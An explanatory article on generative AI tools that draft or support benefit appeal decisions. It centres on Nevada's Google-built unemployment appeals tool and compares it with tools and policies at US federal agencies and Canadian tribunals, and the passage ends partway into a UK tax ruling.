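# Generative AI drafting of benefit and appeal decisions

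## How a benefit appeal is decided and where a drafting tool fits

Public agencies issue written rulings when they grant or refuse benefits such as unemployment insurance or disability payments. The agency's first decision on a claim is called the determination, and the written ruling after an appeal is called the appeal decision. Since 2024, some agencies have tested or introduced generative AI, software that produces new text, to summarize case files and draft rulings. An official called the adjudicator, whose title may be appeals referee, administrative law judge or tribunal member, then edits the draft and signs it.

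Unemployment insurance in the United States is a good example of the process because federal standards cover both how quickly states decide appeals and how well they write the decisions.

### From claim to court

In an invented case, Teresa Boyle is a cook at a hotel in Reno, Nevada. She misses three shifts in a row, and the hotel dismisses her for absence. Boyle says her supervisor approved the days off by phone so she could look after her father following an operation. The hotel's manager says nobody approved them.

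Boyle files a claim. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, the state must notify her former employer, which has 11 days to send the relevant facts. The two accounts conflict, so the agency has to decide why she lost the job. The *Unemployment Insurance Claimant Handbook* (2025) from Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) tells claimants to expect an online questionnaire at this point, not a telephone call. The agency therefore judges Boyle's account from what she typed into a form. It finds that the hotel discharged her for misconduct connected with her work. She must find another job and earn at least her weekly benefit amount in each of up to 15 weeks before she can draw benefits again.

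Boyle has 11 days to appeal, or longer if she shows good cause. A referee then holds a hearing and has a statutory duty to "inquire into and develop all facts bearing on the issues". The appeal decision must rest on the record, which consists of the testimony and documents. Boyle's supervisor first testifies that he gave no approval, but under questioning he concedes that he cannot remember whether she called. Boyle offers a telephone log showing a six-minute call to the supervisor's number. The hotel offers its attendance policy, which requires a manager's written approval, and a warning Boyle received in January for arriving late.

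The referee affirms, modifies or reverses the determination and sends both sides the decision with its findings. The next stage is the Board of Review. The hotel can appeal to the Board as of right if the referee reverses the determination, but the Board may decline to hear Boyle if the referee affirms it. The referee's ruling may therefore be the last full review the state owes a claimant who lost the initial determination. The district court is the stage after the Board.

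Other states have a similar process. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Appeals*, a comparison of state laws, shows that all of them provide a first appeal tribunal and all but a few provide a second stage before a case goes to court. Federal disability claims also move through stages, from a state office's initial decision and reconsideration to a federal administrative law judge, according to slides from the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026).

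### What the decision has to contain

Evaluators score samples of each state's appeals against 31 criteria in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011). One criterion concerns the parts of the written decision. There are six, and if the referee believes Boyle they might read like this:

| Part | Boyle's case |
|---|---|
| Issue | Whether the hotel discharged Boyle for misconduct connected with her work |
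| Findings of fact | Boyle telephoned her supervisor on the evening before the first shift. He agreed to three days off. She did not know that the policy required written approval. |
| Reasoning | The telephone log supports Boyle's account, and the supervisor could not recall the call. An employee who has her supervisor's consent does not willfully disregard her employer's interests. |
| Conclusion of law | The absence was not misconduct under the statute. |
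| Outcome | The referee reverses the determination, and the agency lifts the disqualification. |
| Appeal rights | The hotel has 11 days to appeal to the Board of Review. |

Credibility, the judgment of whom to believe, has no row of its own, but the outcome of this case depends on it. The Department tells evaluators to accept the hearing officer's view of credibility unless it is baseless or clearly unreasonable. It is much stricter about how the officer states the facts. "Her supervisor agreed" is a finding, while "Boyle testified that her supervisor agreed" only reports one party's viewpoint. A decision made up mostly of such reports fails the criterion because a reader cannot tell which facts the officer relied on.

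Findings must also be specific. The Department gives the example of a finding that a claimant was "previously warned", which omits who gave the warning, when, in what form and about what. Omitting these details would do real harm in Boyle's case, because her January warning was about lateness, not missed shifts.

The law to apply comes from a case much like hers, the Supreme Court of Nevada's *Clark County School District vs. Harriet Bundley* (2006). The district dismissed Bundley, a teacher, for eight absences without leave in January and February 2005. Her principal first testified that Bundley had not called in on the last three days, then said she could not recall whether Bundley had. The referee believed the principal, but the Board of Review believed Bundley on the same evidence.

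The court held that the employer must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. Absence generally counts as misconduct only when the employee willfully violates or disregards a reasonable policy, or fails to give proper notice. Once the employer makes an initial showing of willful misconduct, the employee must explain or justify the conduct. The court let the Board's view of the witnesses stand but sent the case back because neither the referee nor the Board had adequately considered whether the unauthorized absences were excessive in themselves. The court could find this gap only because the referee and the Board had set out their reasoning.

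The parties need the reasons too. In the United Kingdom, the Senior President of Tribunals' *Practice Direction reasons for decisions* (2024) requires reasons that explain to the parties why they won or lost and that let an appellate body check for an error of law. The reasons do not usually have to identify all the evidence. If Boyle loses, she needs to know why the referee found the telephone log unpersuasive, because a bare statement that she committed misconduct gives her nothing to contest.

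### Deadlines and backlogs

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard for Appeals Promptness* (1972), a state must issue at least 60 percent of its first-level appeal decisions within 30 days of the appeal and 80 percent within 45 days. The standard responded to the US Supreme Court's concern, in a 1971 case, about delays in paying eligible people. Under federal law, the Secretary of Labor can stop a state's administrative grants if the state fails to comply substantially. *USDOL Key Performance Indicators from a Federal Perspective*, Schloesser's slides from the Department of Labor's Chicago office, gives looser targets for second-level appeals, with half decided within 45 days and 80 percent within 75.

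These percentages count only cases that a state has decided, so a state could meet them for a while by deciding new appeals before old ones. A separate measure covers pending appeals, whose average age should not exceed 30 days. In the year to March 2026 the national average was 149.2 days, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *National Training Conference for Unemployment Insurance Appellate Professionals* (2026), a notice to state agencies. State averages ranged from 7.7 to 630.5 days, and 19 states missed the target. Only one state fell short on the quality of hearings and decisions, so by the government's own measures the states' main problem is delay.

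Some of that time goes into writing. Carl Stanfield, the Nevada department's chief information officer, estimated in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* that a simple ruling takes about 15 minutes and one with many witnesses and exhibits takes up to a day. By his account, hiring does not quickly solve the problem because referees need specialized legal knowledge. Agencies also can't shorten hearings without limiting the parties' right to be heard. Writing looks like the part of the job that could be done faster, so drafting tools appeal to agencies with a backlog. How much they could help depends on the stage at which cases wait. If Boyle waits four months for a hearing date, faster drafting shortens her wait only insofar as it frees referees to hold more hearings.

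### What the software does

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. By repeating that step, it can produce whole pages. Given a hearing transcript and an instruction to write an appeal decision, it produces text in the form of one. A tool that works from text needs a transcript in every case, which adds a step to the process. Nevada law requires a record of the testimony but does not require a transcript unless someone seeks further review.

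A model's general training does not give it the current text of every state's unemployment law or any information about Teresa Boyle. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies some of what is missing. Before the model writes, the system searches a chosen collection, such as the state's statutes and earlier appeal decisions, and adds the relevant passages to the request. For Boyle's appeal, it might retrieve the misconduct statute and the *Bundley* opinion. Staff can update the collection by replacing a document, without changing the model.

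Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model itself. Developers continue training it on chosen examples, such as several thousand past rulings, until its output has a similar structure and vocabulary. The model may also pick up patterns of reasoning in the examples, good or bad, and deleting the example files afterwards does not remove them.

Either kind of system can still hallucinate, or produce a statement its sources do not support. A draft might mention a written warning to Boyle about missed shifts when no such warning existed. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer with Nevada Legal Services, said in Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that a court may be unable to overturn a ruling based on an invented fact, because it cannot substitute its own view of the facts. But the statute makes the Board's findings of fact conclusive only "if supported by evidence",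 so a court could still reject a finding that relied on the invented warning. A half-true finding is harder to correct. If a draft states that the supervisor refused the leave, and the referee and then the Board adopt that finding, a court will find testimony to support it, because the supervisor said so before he admitted that he could not remember.

### Four levels of help

A tool can enter Boyle's case at several points, and the referee's remaining work differs a good deal from one to the next.

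The most limited use of the tool is to find documents. The referee asks for the hotel's rules on absence, and the tool returns the attendance policy, the January warning and *Bundley*. The referee reads them and does everything else. The most likely failure is that the search misses a document, such as the telephone log in a badly scanned attachment.

When the tool summarizes the record, it condenses the testimony and exhibits into a page or two, so the referee may be working from the tool's selection of what mattered. If the tool writes that the supervisor "denied approving the leave," it reports his first answer accurately but omits his second, which could decide the case. The referee attended the hearing and may well notice the omission, but is less likely to after a few weeks and dozens of other hearings. Even a perfect summary contains no findings, so the referee still has to choose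 between the two accounts.

In drafting to a chosen outcome, the referee first decides the case and then instructs the tool, for example, that Boyle is credible and the determination should be reversed. The tool writes the findings and reasons, which may differ from the referee's own. Suppose the telephone log persuaded the referee, but the draft justifies Boyle's absence as a family emergency. Once the referee signs, the emergency becomes the official ground, and the Board of Review will examine reasoning that nobody used to decide the case. The tool would also have written an equally fluent ruling for the hotel if instructed to. A referee who has to write the reasons may discover that they do not hold, and using the tool makes this less likely.

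Drafting with a recommended outcome reverses the order. The tool processes the transcript and exhibits, proposes who should win and writes the reasons, and the referee then reviews both. In Boyle's case, it might propose to affirm the disqualification because the policy required written approval and she had none. That draft would look well organized and cite a real exhibit, but it would not address the credibility dispute or whether Boyle acted willfully, which is the decisive question under *Bundley*. To correct it, the referee would have to reject the conclusion as well as the wording, and may be drawn toward the proposed answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nevada's unemployment appeals tool works at this level. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a technology award, describes a system that offers recommendations while referees keep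 full authority to decide.

As an outsider, Boyle could not tell these arrangements apart, because each ends in a ruling signed by the referee. An agency can also move from one to another without changing its appeal procedure. In automation creep, a tool that assists decisions gradually becomes one that in effect makes them. The rules can stay the same and the adjudicator can still sign each ruling while studying the record less, as happened with some earlier government tools.

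## Nevada's unemployment appeals tool

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation began talks with Google in 2023 about a tool that would process the record of an unemployment appeal, recommend who should win and draft the ruling. Gizmodo called the planned system the first of its kind in the country. In 2025 department officials said it was already in use, but in March 2026 they were still testing it on old appeals.

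### The backlog and the contract

Nevada's economy relies on hospitality and entertainment, so the closures of 2020 hit it unusually hard. New unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, Route Fifty reported. Congress then added a separate program, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered more kinds of workers under new rules. Claimants applied to the wrong program, states paid the wrong amounts, and many of the mistakes took appeal hearings to resolve. More than 40,000 appeals were waiting when Christopher Sewell took over the Nevada agency in 2023.

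By each of three counts, referees had cleared roughly three-quarters or more of that backlog without generative AI before the state bought the tool. Edelman (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, puts the remaining backlog at 10,000 cases in the summer of 2024. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, gives a similar figure in *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion column in The Nevada Independent, and adds that only 1,500 of those appeals dated from the pandemic. Sewell told Gizmodo in September 2024 that fewer than 5,000 remained. By then the department's difficulty was probably keeping up with new appeals. A July 2024 department memo, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, cited "unforeseen staffing shortages" with a "substantial impact" on regular operations.

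The talks with Google started with a sales call. Over the following months, the department ran dozens of tests on transcripts from hearings of varying complexity, and Sewell concluded that Google had "a solid product". The Board of Examiners, which consists of the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general, then approved the purchase in August 2024.

The Nevada Board of Examiners' *Public Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2024) for that meeting includes a two-page summary of the contract. The state bought the service through a reseller, Carahsoft Technology Corporation, for at most $1,025,750, all of it federal money. The department sought no competing bids because it used an existing statewide contract for cloud services. It agreed to pay $229,937.50 a quarter for Google's development and support work and $26,500 a quarter for "Day 2" support, which means running the system after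 launch. Four quarters of these payments equal the maximum, so the department was budgeting for a year. The end date of July 1, 2025 fits that plan, but a typing error on the form puts the start in August 2025 and the contract's length at minus 31 days.

Edelman gives a higher cost for the contract, roughly $1.38 million. The difference may be spending outside the Carahsoft agreement, but neither document itemizes it. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported a total price of $2.6 million. The department had spent about $1.1 million of that after 19 months, little more than the original one-year maximum.

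### From hearing to signature

Referees hold hearings by Zoom, and software transcribes the recording. The transcript goes into the tool with the documents the parties submitted. In Teresa Boyle's case, the documents would include her telephone log, the hotel's attendance policy and the January warning.

The department built the tool in Vertex AI Studio, a Google cloud service for adapting existing language models to particular tasks. The tool compares each case with state and federal law and earlier appeals. It then produces a summary and a draft ruling that recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim and cites the law it relies on.

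The referee who held the hearing checks the draft and, if they agree with the recommendation, signs and issues the ruling. If they disagree, they revise the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy. Officials told The Nevada Independent that two state workers would take part in each case, but the newspaper's article describes only the referee's role.

Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it means that referees set off an inquiry when they rewrite a draft and not when they sign one. If a referee wrongly accepts a draft, the next safeguard inside the department is a governance committee that monitors the system for hallucinations and bias. Carl Stanfield, the department's technology chief, said the committee would meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch. The committee could notice a recurring fault at a quarterly meeting,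 but a claimant has only 11 days to appeal.

Accounts differ on how the department adapted Google's model. Valentina Bonaparte, a department spokesperson, said in 2024 that the state would use retrieval-augmented generation with a database of Nevada unemployment law and previous appeals, rather than train a new model. But Stanfield described a period when staff would fine-tune the model, and Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* described it as trained on the state's unemployment law and policies.

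The evidence better supports describing the tool as using retrieval, because Bonaparte was answering the technical question directly, while people often use "trained" and "fine-tuned" loosely for any adjustment to a system. The Board of Examiners' summary calls the product only "Google AI", which doesn't settle the question. In its 2025 award entry, Nevada DETR wrote that referees' decisions and feedback "refine the AI". That could mean adding new rulings to the database, rewriting the instructions or training the model further. If staff train the model further, deleting a faulty ruling will not by itself remove its influence.

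### Testing and the 90 percent requirement

In September 2024 the department expected to launch the tool within several months. A year and a half later it was still running the tool on old appeals and checking the answers. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that getting the tool to rule correctly "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

The contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct 90 percent of the time. The department wanted a somewhat higher rate. Nobody has published the rate the tool achieved, the number of old appeals used in the tests or the instructions the state workers followed when they judged its decisions. It is therefore unclear, for instance, whether they counted a right outcome with a wrong reason as correct. At 90 percent, referees would have to catch and reverse 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 appeals.

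In testing, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Sewell said the department had fixed both problems. He did not explain what caused them or how staff confirmed the fixes.

Either fault could change the outcome of a case. If the tool missed Boyle's telephone log, its draft would probably find that she never called her supervisor, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that an exhibit had been missed. A wrong statute is easier to spot, provided the referee looks it up. Wrong citations could come from an outdated collection of laws. David Colborne, an IT manager and columnist, notes in The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI* that the Legislature updates its online law library only every two years. Between updates, somebody has to find each amendment and new regulation and add it to whatever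 database the tool searches.

The department planned to start using the tool within weeks of the March 2026 report. In later opinion columns, Driscoll wrote that the department "has rolled out" the tool and Colborne wrote that it "is rolling out" the tool, but neither described an actual case. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a count or evaluation of rulings drafted with the tool, so it is uncertain whether any claimant has received one.

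### The results reported in 2025

Officials had already described the tool as a working system before the 2026 account of testing.

| Date | Source | Status of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Gizmodo | Launch expected within several months |
| May 2025 | Route Fifty | In use, with referees receiving recommended decisions |
| 2025 | Nevada DETR | Implemented, with turnaround time cut by up to 75 percent |
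| March 2026 | The Nevada Independent | In testing on old appeals, with use due in the coming weeks |

The May 2025 account came from an interview with Stanfield, who spoke of the tool in the present tense. He said that work which used to take a referee hours "now takes five minutes" and that the backlog was "pretty much caught up now". The department made broader claims in its entry for an award from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, reporting faster decisions, better consistency and fairness across cases, and timeliness that regularly exceeded federal benchmarks.

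The department gave little evidence for the 75 percent reduction. It did not state how many appeals it measured, over what period, or how long they took before. It described the reduction as a cut in "decision turnaround time" in one place and in "case preparation time" in another. The difference matters to claimants because preparation time excludes the wait for a hearing. The entry also says that decisions that once took days or weeks are now ready for final review in minutes. Going from one eight-hour day to ten minutes would be a cut of about 98 percent, so the two claims cannot describe the same measurement. Route Fifty's report that the process became four times faster is not independent support, because it restates the 75 percent figure and also came from the department.

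The department also wrongly attributed the timeliness benchmarks, and the "external validation" of the improvement, to the Department of Justice. The US Department of Labor sets those benchmarks, so "DOJ" in the entry is probably a slip for "DOL". Meeting the benchmarks would be weak evidence that the tool helped, because a state that has worked through its oldest cases will decide more of its new ones on time whatever software it uses, and Nevada's backlog had been falling since 2023.

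In 2025, officials probably presented test results and expected savings as if referees were already issuing rulings with the tool. A limited live trial that the department later stopped could also reconcile the two sets of statements, but neither Sewell nor Stanfield mentioned one. The 2026 account deserves more weight because it is later and more specific, and because the department had no obvious reason to invent a delay that made it look worse. Sewell was the named contact for the award entry and the main source for the story about testing. Until the department publishes figures from live cases, its 2025 results can't show that the tool shortens appeals.

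### The case for the tool

The department mainly argues that delay hurts people. An eligible claimant who wins after months of waiting may already have missed rent or car payments. Sewell has also treated accuracy as part of the tool's purpose. He wants eligible people to get their benefits, and he knows that some of these rulings will end up in court.

Officials also expect the tool to help with legal research. Stanfield said it could find a provision that a referee had never seen, which would make it useful for training. The department argues that referees would have more time to judge witnesses' credibility and interpret the law. It also expects more consistent rulings, since the tool would apply the same legal principles in every case. That would benefit claimants whose results now depend on which referee they get. But a tool that misreads a statute could repeat the mistake across hundreds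 of appeals, rather than only in one referee's cases.

Preparing for another crisis is a stronger reason for the purchase than the old backlog, which was mostly gone. Stanfield said the state did not want to be "caught flat footed again". Claims rose tenfold in 2020, and no agency can recruit and train referees that fast. Software can take on more cases quickly, but a referee would still have to hold each hearing and check each draft, and referees would have the least time to check during a surge.

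Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernization in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, said in Gizmodo that the project could be worthwhile if claimants got their money sooner, the department watched closely for hallucinations, and referees had enough time for a thorough review. She thought a state should introduce such a tool only after showing that it is at least as good as a person. The 90 percent requirement does not show this, because the department has not reported how often reviewers would judge a referee's own ruling correct under the same test.

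Colborne accepts AI in principle but doubts that it will improve much here. New Jersey's labor commissioner once brought lawmakers a box holding 7,119 pages of federal unemployment rules, and Nevada adds more than 100 pages of its own. Colborne argues that faster software applied to the same rules will produce the same frustrating results sooner. That is a fair warning about the tool's limits, but claimants who would win under the existing rules still benefit from an earlier decision.

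### Notice, consent and reliance

State Senator Dina Neal, a Democrat from North Las Vegas, objects that the state can send a person's appeal through the tool without that person's knowledge or consent. Driscoll adds that claimants cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether the department will inform them. The department's published answers cover human review and data security but do not explain why the department could not tell claimants.

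Telling claimants that software drafts rulings is easier to defend than giving them a right to refuse it. Claimants have never chosen how a referee writes a ruling, and a right to opt out would require the department to maintain two procedures. Adding a sentence to the hearing notice would cost almost nothing and would help claimants protect themselves. If Boyle knew that software had drafted the ruling and had once missed documents, she would have a reason to check whether the findings mention her telephone log.

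Neal also objects to giving Google access to so much government data. Appeal files can contain Social Security numbers, tax records and details of a claimant's health and family. Bonaparte said the contract denies Google access to personally identifiable information and prohibits it from using the confidential data for other purposes. The data must stay in the continental United States, and the state will control the encryption keys. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent and judged the platform itself secure.

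A 2024 state policy prohibits agencies from using personal data in AI without anonymizing it. Hearing transcripts contain many names and personal histories, and the department has not publicly explained whether it removes them before the model processes a case. The Governor's Technology Office, which published the policy, mostly sets statewide standards and is not involved in the daily running of agency projects, so the department that bought the tool is largely responsible for checking compliance.

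The objection most relevant to who makes the decision is that referees may come to rely on the AI's drafts. Senator Skip Daly, a Democrat from Sparks, predicted as much: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants at these hearings, argued that the promised time savings depend on a cursory review. Michele Evermore, a former deputy director for unemployment modernization policy at the Department of Labor, worried about referees who only have to tick a box while managers press them to clear cases. Driscoll thinks that a referee who often rejected drafts would come to look like a bottleneck. Son worried more about reviewers trusting the platform's output too much than about its security. The union for state workers, Local 4041 of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, said AI should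 never replace its members' judgment and experience.

Sewell says that the AI is only a tool and that a person reviews everything. This describes the procedure but doesn't address the worry that the review will become a formality. A Google spokesperson, asked about automation bias, also gave a rather general answer, saying that the company helps customers identify and address potential bias and comply with the law.

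Stanfield gave a better answer, which was that referees took part in the hearing and so "know what they're looking for." Having been there helps a referee notice testimony missing from a draft, but it is weaker protection against the faults that testing found. A referee does not learn which statute applies by attending a hearing, and may not remember an exhibit that nobody discussed aloud. Stanfield also said that referees would not have to research the law as intensively. If the tool does some of that research for them, they will be less able to recognize a wrong citation.

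Some critics also doubt the tool's accuracy because of older research. Edelman cites a study by researchers at Yale and Stanford which found that legal research tools using retrieval gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. Those tools were commercial products from 2024 or earlier, and they answered research questions instead of drafting rulings from a hearing. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figures are a poor guide to how Nevada's tool would perform now. Matthew Dahl, who co-wrote the study, raised a related concern that is still relevant. He said that when a model recommends a decision and a person edits it, officials or a court may struggle to work out where an error came from. The department could reduce that problem by keeping each original draft and a record of the documents the tool retrieved with the signed ruling.

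Neal sponsored a 2025 bill that would have greatly increased state oversight of AI, but it failed. She plans to introduce another in the 2027 session. Driscoll objects that people appealing now cannot wait that long.

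## Tools in other benefit agencies and tribunals

Nevada's tool recommends an outcome and writes the reasons. Most of the tools that other benefit agencies have described do less, usually finding documents or summarizing the record. Two Canadian tribunals prohibit using AI in the reasons for a decision, while a tax judge in the United Kingdom has explained in a published ruling how he used AI to produce it. The evidence comes mostly from plans, policies and officials' statements, so it shows what each tool is for more clearly than how well it works.

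### Veterans' disability claims

In fiscal year 2025, more than 6.9 million veterans and family members received over $195 billion in disability compensation from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026). Sterling Thomas is chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. To receive compensation, a veteran must have an illness or injury that began or worsened in service, and the payment depends on a rating of the condition's severity.

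The PACT Act of 2022 expanded benefits for veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards. It brought in more claims and made them harder to decide, because claims processors must match the places and dates of a veteran's service with the conditions the law links to particular exposures.

One VA tool already in use fills in parts of a draft memo about a veteran's exposure. The memo could take 30 to 60 minutes to complete by hand, VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said in Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*. He gave no time for a prefilled memo, so the time saved is unknown. He also said the software "does not make any decisions about the claims." The memo is not itself a decision, but a determination can depend on it. If a veteran was deployed near a burn pit and the software leaves out that deployment, the processor may never consider the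 illnesses linked to burn pits.

The memo tool's help is closest to summarizing the record, one of the four levels of help. Kasperowicz called the technique machine learning, a term that covers much more than generative AI, so the tool may work more like automatic form-filling than text generation.

VA's 2025 inventory of AI uses lists two more tools that were still in development or acquisition. One of them, the automated ratings summarization tool, would cut the time a processor spends sorting through documents about a claimed condition. The processor would still choose the rating, but might base it on evidence the software selected. A veteran whose back pain varies from month to month could get too low a rating if the summary included only the milder reports.

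The other planned tool, AICES, is an AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps toward a goal. It would index health and service records, including evidence of a diagnosis, its severity and its connection to military service. Indexing belongs to the most limited level, finding documents. But VA also expects AICES to reduce "unnecessary in-person exams" by making better use of clinical evidence already in the file. Someone has to judge whether that evidence is enough. If processors leave that judgment to the agent, it will influence what the record contains before anyone begins to decide the claim, and a later reader of the ruling will not see that an exam was skipped.

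In its AI strategy, published in autumn 2025, VA predicts that AI will be able to automate "preliminary adjudication" and help deliver benefits in "minutes not months". "Preliminary adjudication" could mean that software proposes a rating and its grounds before a processor opens the file, in which case VA would be drafting with a recommended outcome, as Nevada plans to. It could also mean something smaller, such as checking whether a claim is complete. Neither Nextgov/FCW nor Thomas connects the phrase to a particular tool.

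Thomas warned that even the designers of generative systems may not fully understand how the systems produce their output, which could make errors harder for VA to detect. This matters more for a recommended rating than for a summary. A processor can compare a summary with the file without knowing how the model works, but the reasons in a draft rating may not be what led the model to its recommendation. Thomas also said it can be hard to identify who is accountable for a decision made with generative AI, a problem that a veteran would face on appeal.

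VA officials say AI will not replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026). Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, said that some VA employees had reported incorrect information from claims-processing technologies. Her remark is secondhand and concerns these technologies in general, so it is a reason to test the memo tool, not evidence that the memos are wrong.

VA's shrinking backlog is not good evidence for the tools either. VA cut its backlog of disability claims by 61 percent in a year, and in February 2026 it announced that the backlog of compensation and pension claims had fallen below 100,000 for the first time since May 2020. Kasperowicz attributed the 61 percent reduction to workload management and overtime. Nevada's referees had also cleared most of their backlog before the state bought its tool.

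All of these tools help with determinations. A veteran who disagrees with a determination can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges write decisions with findings and reasons. Nextgov/FCW and Thomas mention no drafting tool at the Board, but they were describing the claims process, so it is uncertain whether the Board's judges draft with AI.

### Social Security and pensions

The US Social Security Administration has announced several generative tools for its staff, but none is mainly for writing disability rulings. In 2025 it introduced a chatbot to help employees create and summarize content, do research and write code, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). The agency had said it intended to use technology to make up for workforce cuts. It had another new chatbot by May 2026, according to *National Hearing Centers To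 Close* (2026), a blog post that quotes Federal News Network.

A general chatbot has no fixed place among the four levels. An employee could ask it to shorten a medical report or to write the reasons for refusing a claim, and it would probably attempt both. So the level of help depends on the agency's rules and whether employees follow them, which is harder for an outsider to check than the design of a specialized tool.

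The agency's policy assistant has a much clearer role, which is to answer employees' policy questions with links to the policies. Chief AI officer Brian Peltier told a technology forum in June 2026 that staff used to struggle to find guidance in older systems and sometimes searched Google instead, MeriTalk reported. The agency loaded its policy documents into a vector database, which lets software search them by meaning as well as by exact words.

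The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation to find documents. The links are an advantage because an employee can read the rule itself before applying it. Peltier said that use of the assistant had "exploded" and that frontline employees relied on it daily. This suggests that staff find it convenient, but he gave no figure for how often its answers were right. The agency has also made the assistant available inside its other software, so a future drafting tool could use it to look up the law.

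In March 2025, Social Security also announced that it would finish the national rollout of its Hearing Recording and Transcriptions system that month. The system records appeal hearings and uses generative AI to transcribe them, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025). Transcribing a hearing involves no assessment of the evidence, so the system falls below all four levels, but the transcripts supply the text that a summarizing or drafting tool would need. Nevada had to add transcription to its process, whereas Social Security was already extending it to every hearing office.

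A fourth project checks the reasons an official has written. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a federal investment of $1,980,560 to upgrade several Social Security systems, including one that processes cases and one that analyzes medical language. The upgraded software would flag possible problems in the rationale for a decision and give adjudicators information about occupations while they work. For example, if an examiner wrote that a claimant could return to work as a hotel cook, the software might flag that the job requires more standing than the medical evidence suggests the claimant can do.

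Unlike a drafting tool, software that checks an official's reasons runs after the official has written them. The examiner has to form a view and defend it before the software responds, so no machine-written conclusion can influence the examiner at the start. Examiners could still learn to write whatever avoids a flag, even when their first version was better. The project began in October 2024 and is still active. The Fund forecasts that it could save thousands of work hours a year. Social Security's older Insight program similarly checks draft hearing decisions for errors.

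It is uncertain whether the agency also has, or plans, a tool that writes decisions. The Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), which in August sought outside ideas about AI and AI agents, mentions no such tool. Its questions cover how to choose projects, hire specialists, build the technical systems, train staff and govern the results. The agency may not have settled on automated drafting, since it is still asking how to select AI projects, but a planning document would not necessarily list every tool under development.

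Anyone looking for such a tool also has to know that the Social Security Administration now uses "super intelligence" where it used to say AI. The new term appears on *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the web page that links to the agency's strategy and inventory. Researchers normally reserve the term for a system far more capable than people, but the page says Social Security has used super intelligence for more than 20 years, so the agency plainly means the same software as before. The linked documents still have "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles.

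The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) is a smaller federal body that insures private-sector pensions. Its inventory of AI uses includes a generative tool that would summarize information about a pension plan as context for writing a report on it. The tool was still in development or acquisition. The report would cover a plan rather than decide one person's claim, but summarizing can easily lead to drafting, because asking a model to turn a summary into a report takes only one more instruction.

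### Two Canadian tribunals

Canada's Veterans Review and Appeal Board hears appeals from veterans and from members of the armed forces and the national police. In its public statement on AI, the board permits its members and staff to use AI to find documents, write summaries, do research and make text clearer. They must use government-approved tools and verify the output before relying on it. AI may not replace a board member's judgment or "generate the reasoning that determines the outcome of a case."

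The Board therefore allows help up to the level of summarizing the record. The rule clearly excludes drafts that recommend an outcome. It is less clear whether it excludes drafting reasons for an outcome the member has already chosen, because the member could argue that reasons written afterwards did not determine anything. The stricter reading is more convincing, because writing reasons is not among the permitted uses and the Board expects its members to apply the law themselves. There is still a gray area between improving a member's rough notes and supplying the argument they lack. If a member writes "log supports her, supervisor vague" and the software returns two polished paragraphs on credibility, it has added reasoning as well as improved the wording.

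The Social Security Tribunal of Canada hears appeals about unemployment insurance and public pensions. Under its policy, *The Social Security Tribunal’s use of AI* (2026), in effect since July 9, members do not use AI to analyze evidence, explore facts or issues, decide a case or write decisions. The tribunal does use AI for captions at video hearings, informal transcripts, proofreading and help with translating finished decisions.

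The two policies differ most over summaries. The veterans' board treats a summary as support work that a member can verify. The Social Security Tribunal's ban on analyzing evidence seems to rule out summaries of disputed testimony, since choosing what to include requires judging what matters. The stricter rule would help in a case like Teresa Boyle's, because the member would have to go through the supervisor's testimony and would see both his denial and his later admission that he could not remember. The drawback is that members must also read long files whose details don't affect the decision.

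The Social Security Tribunal also handles transcripts cautiously. Members can review them alongside the recording and listen to any sentence they doubt. Proofreading carries a smaller risk, but an editing tool could still shorten "she may have called her supervisor" to "she called her supervisor", which would state a possibility as a finding of fact.

Both policies depend on members following them, and neither sets out how the tribunal would detect a breach. The Social Security Tribunal's rule covers its members, but its support staff come from a separate organization with its own AI strategy. If support staff gave members AI summaries of case files, the members could follow the rule and still work from evidence selected by a model.

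### A tax ruling in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's First-tier Tribunal hears appeals about both benefits and tax. Christopher McNall, a judge in its Tax Chamber, disclosed his use of AI in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The dispute involved about £15 million and 11 appeals over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, but this ruling was about the taxpayers' request for five categories of documents from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. Both sides agreed to a decision on paper, and McNall worked from five written submissions and their enclosures.

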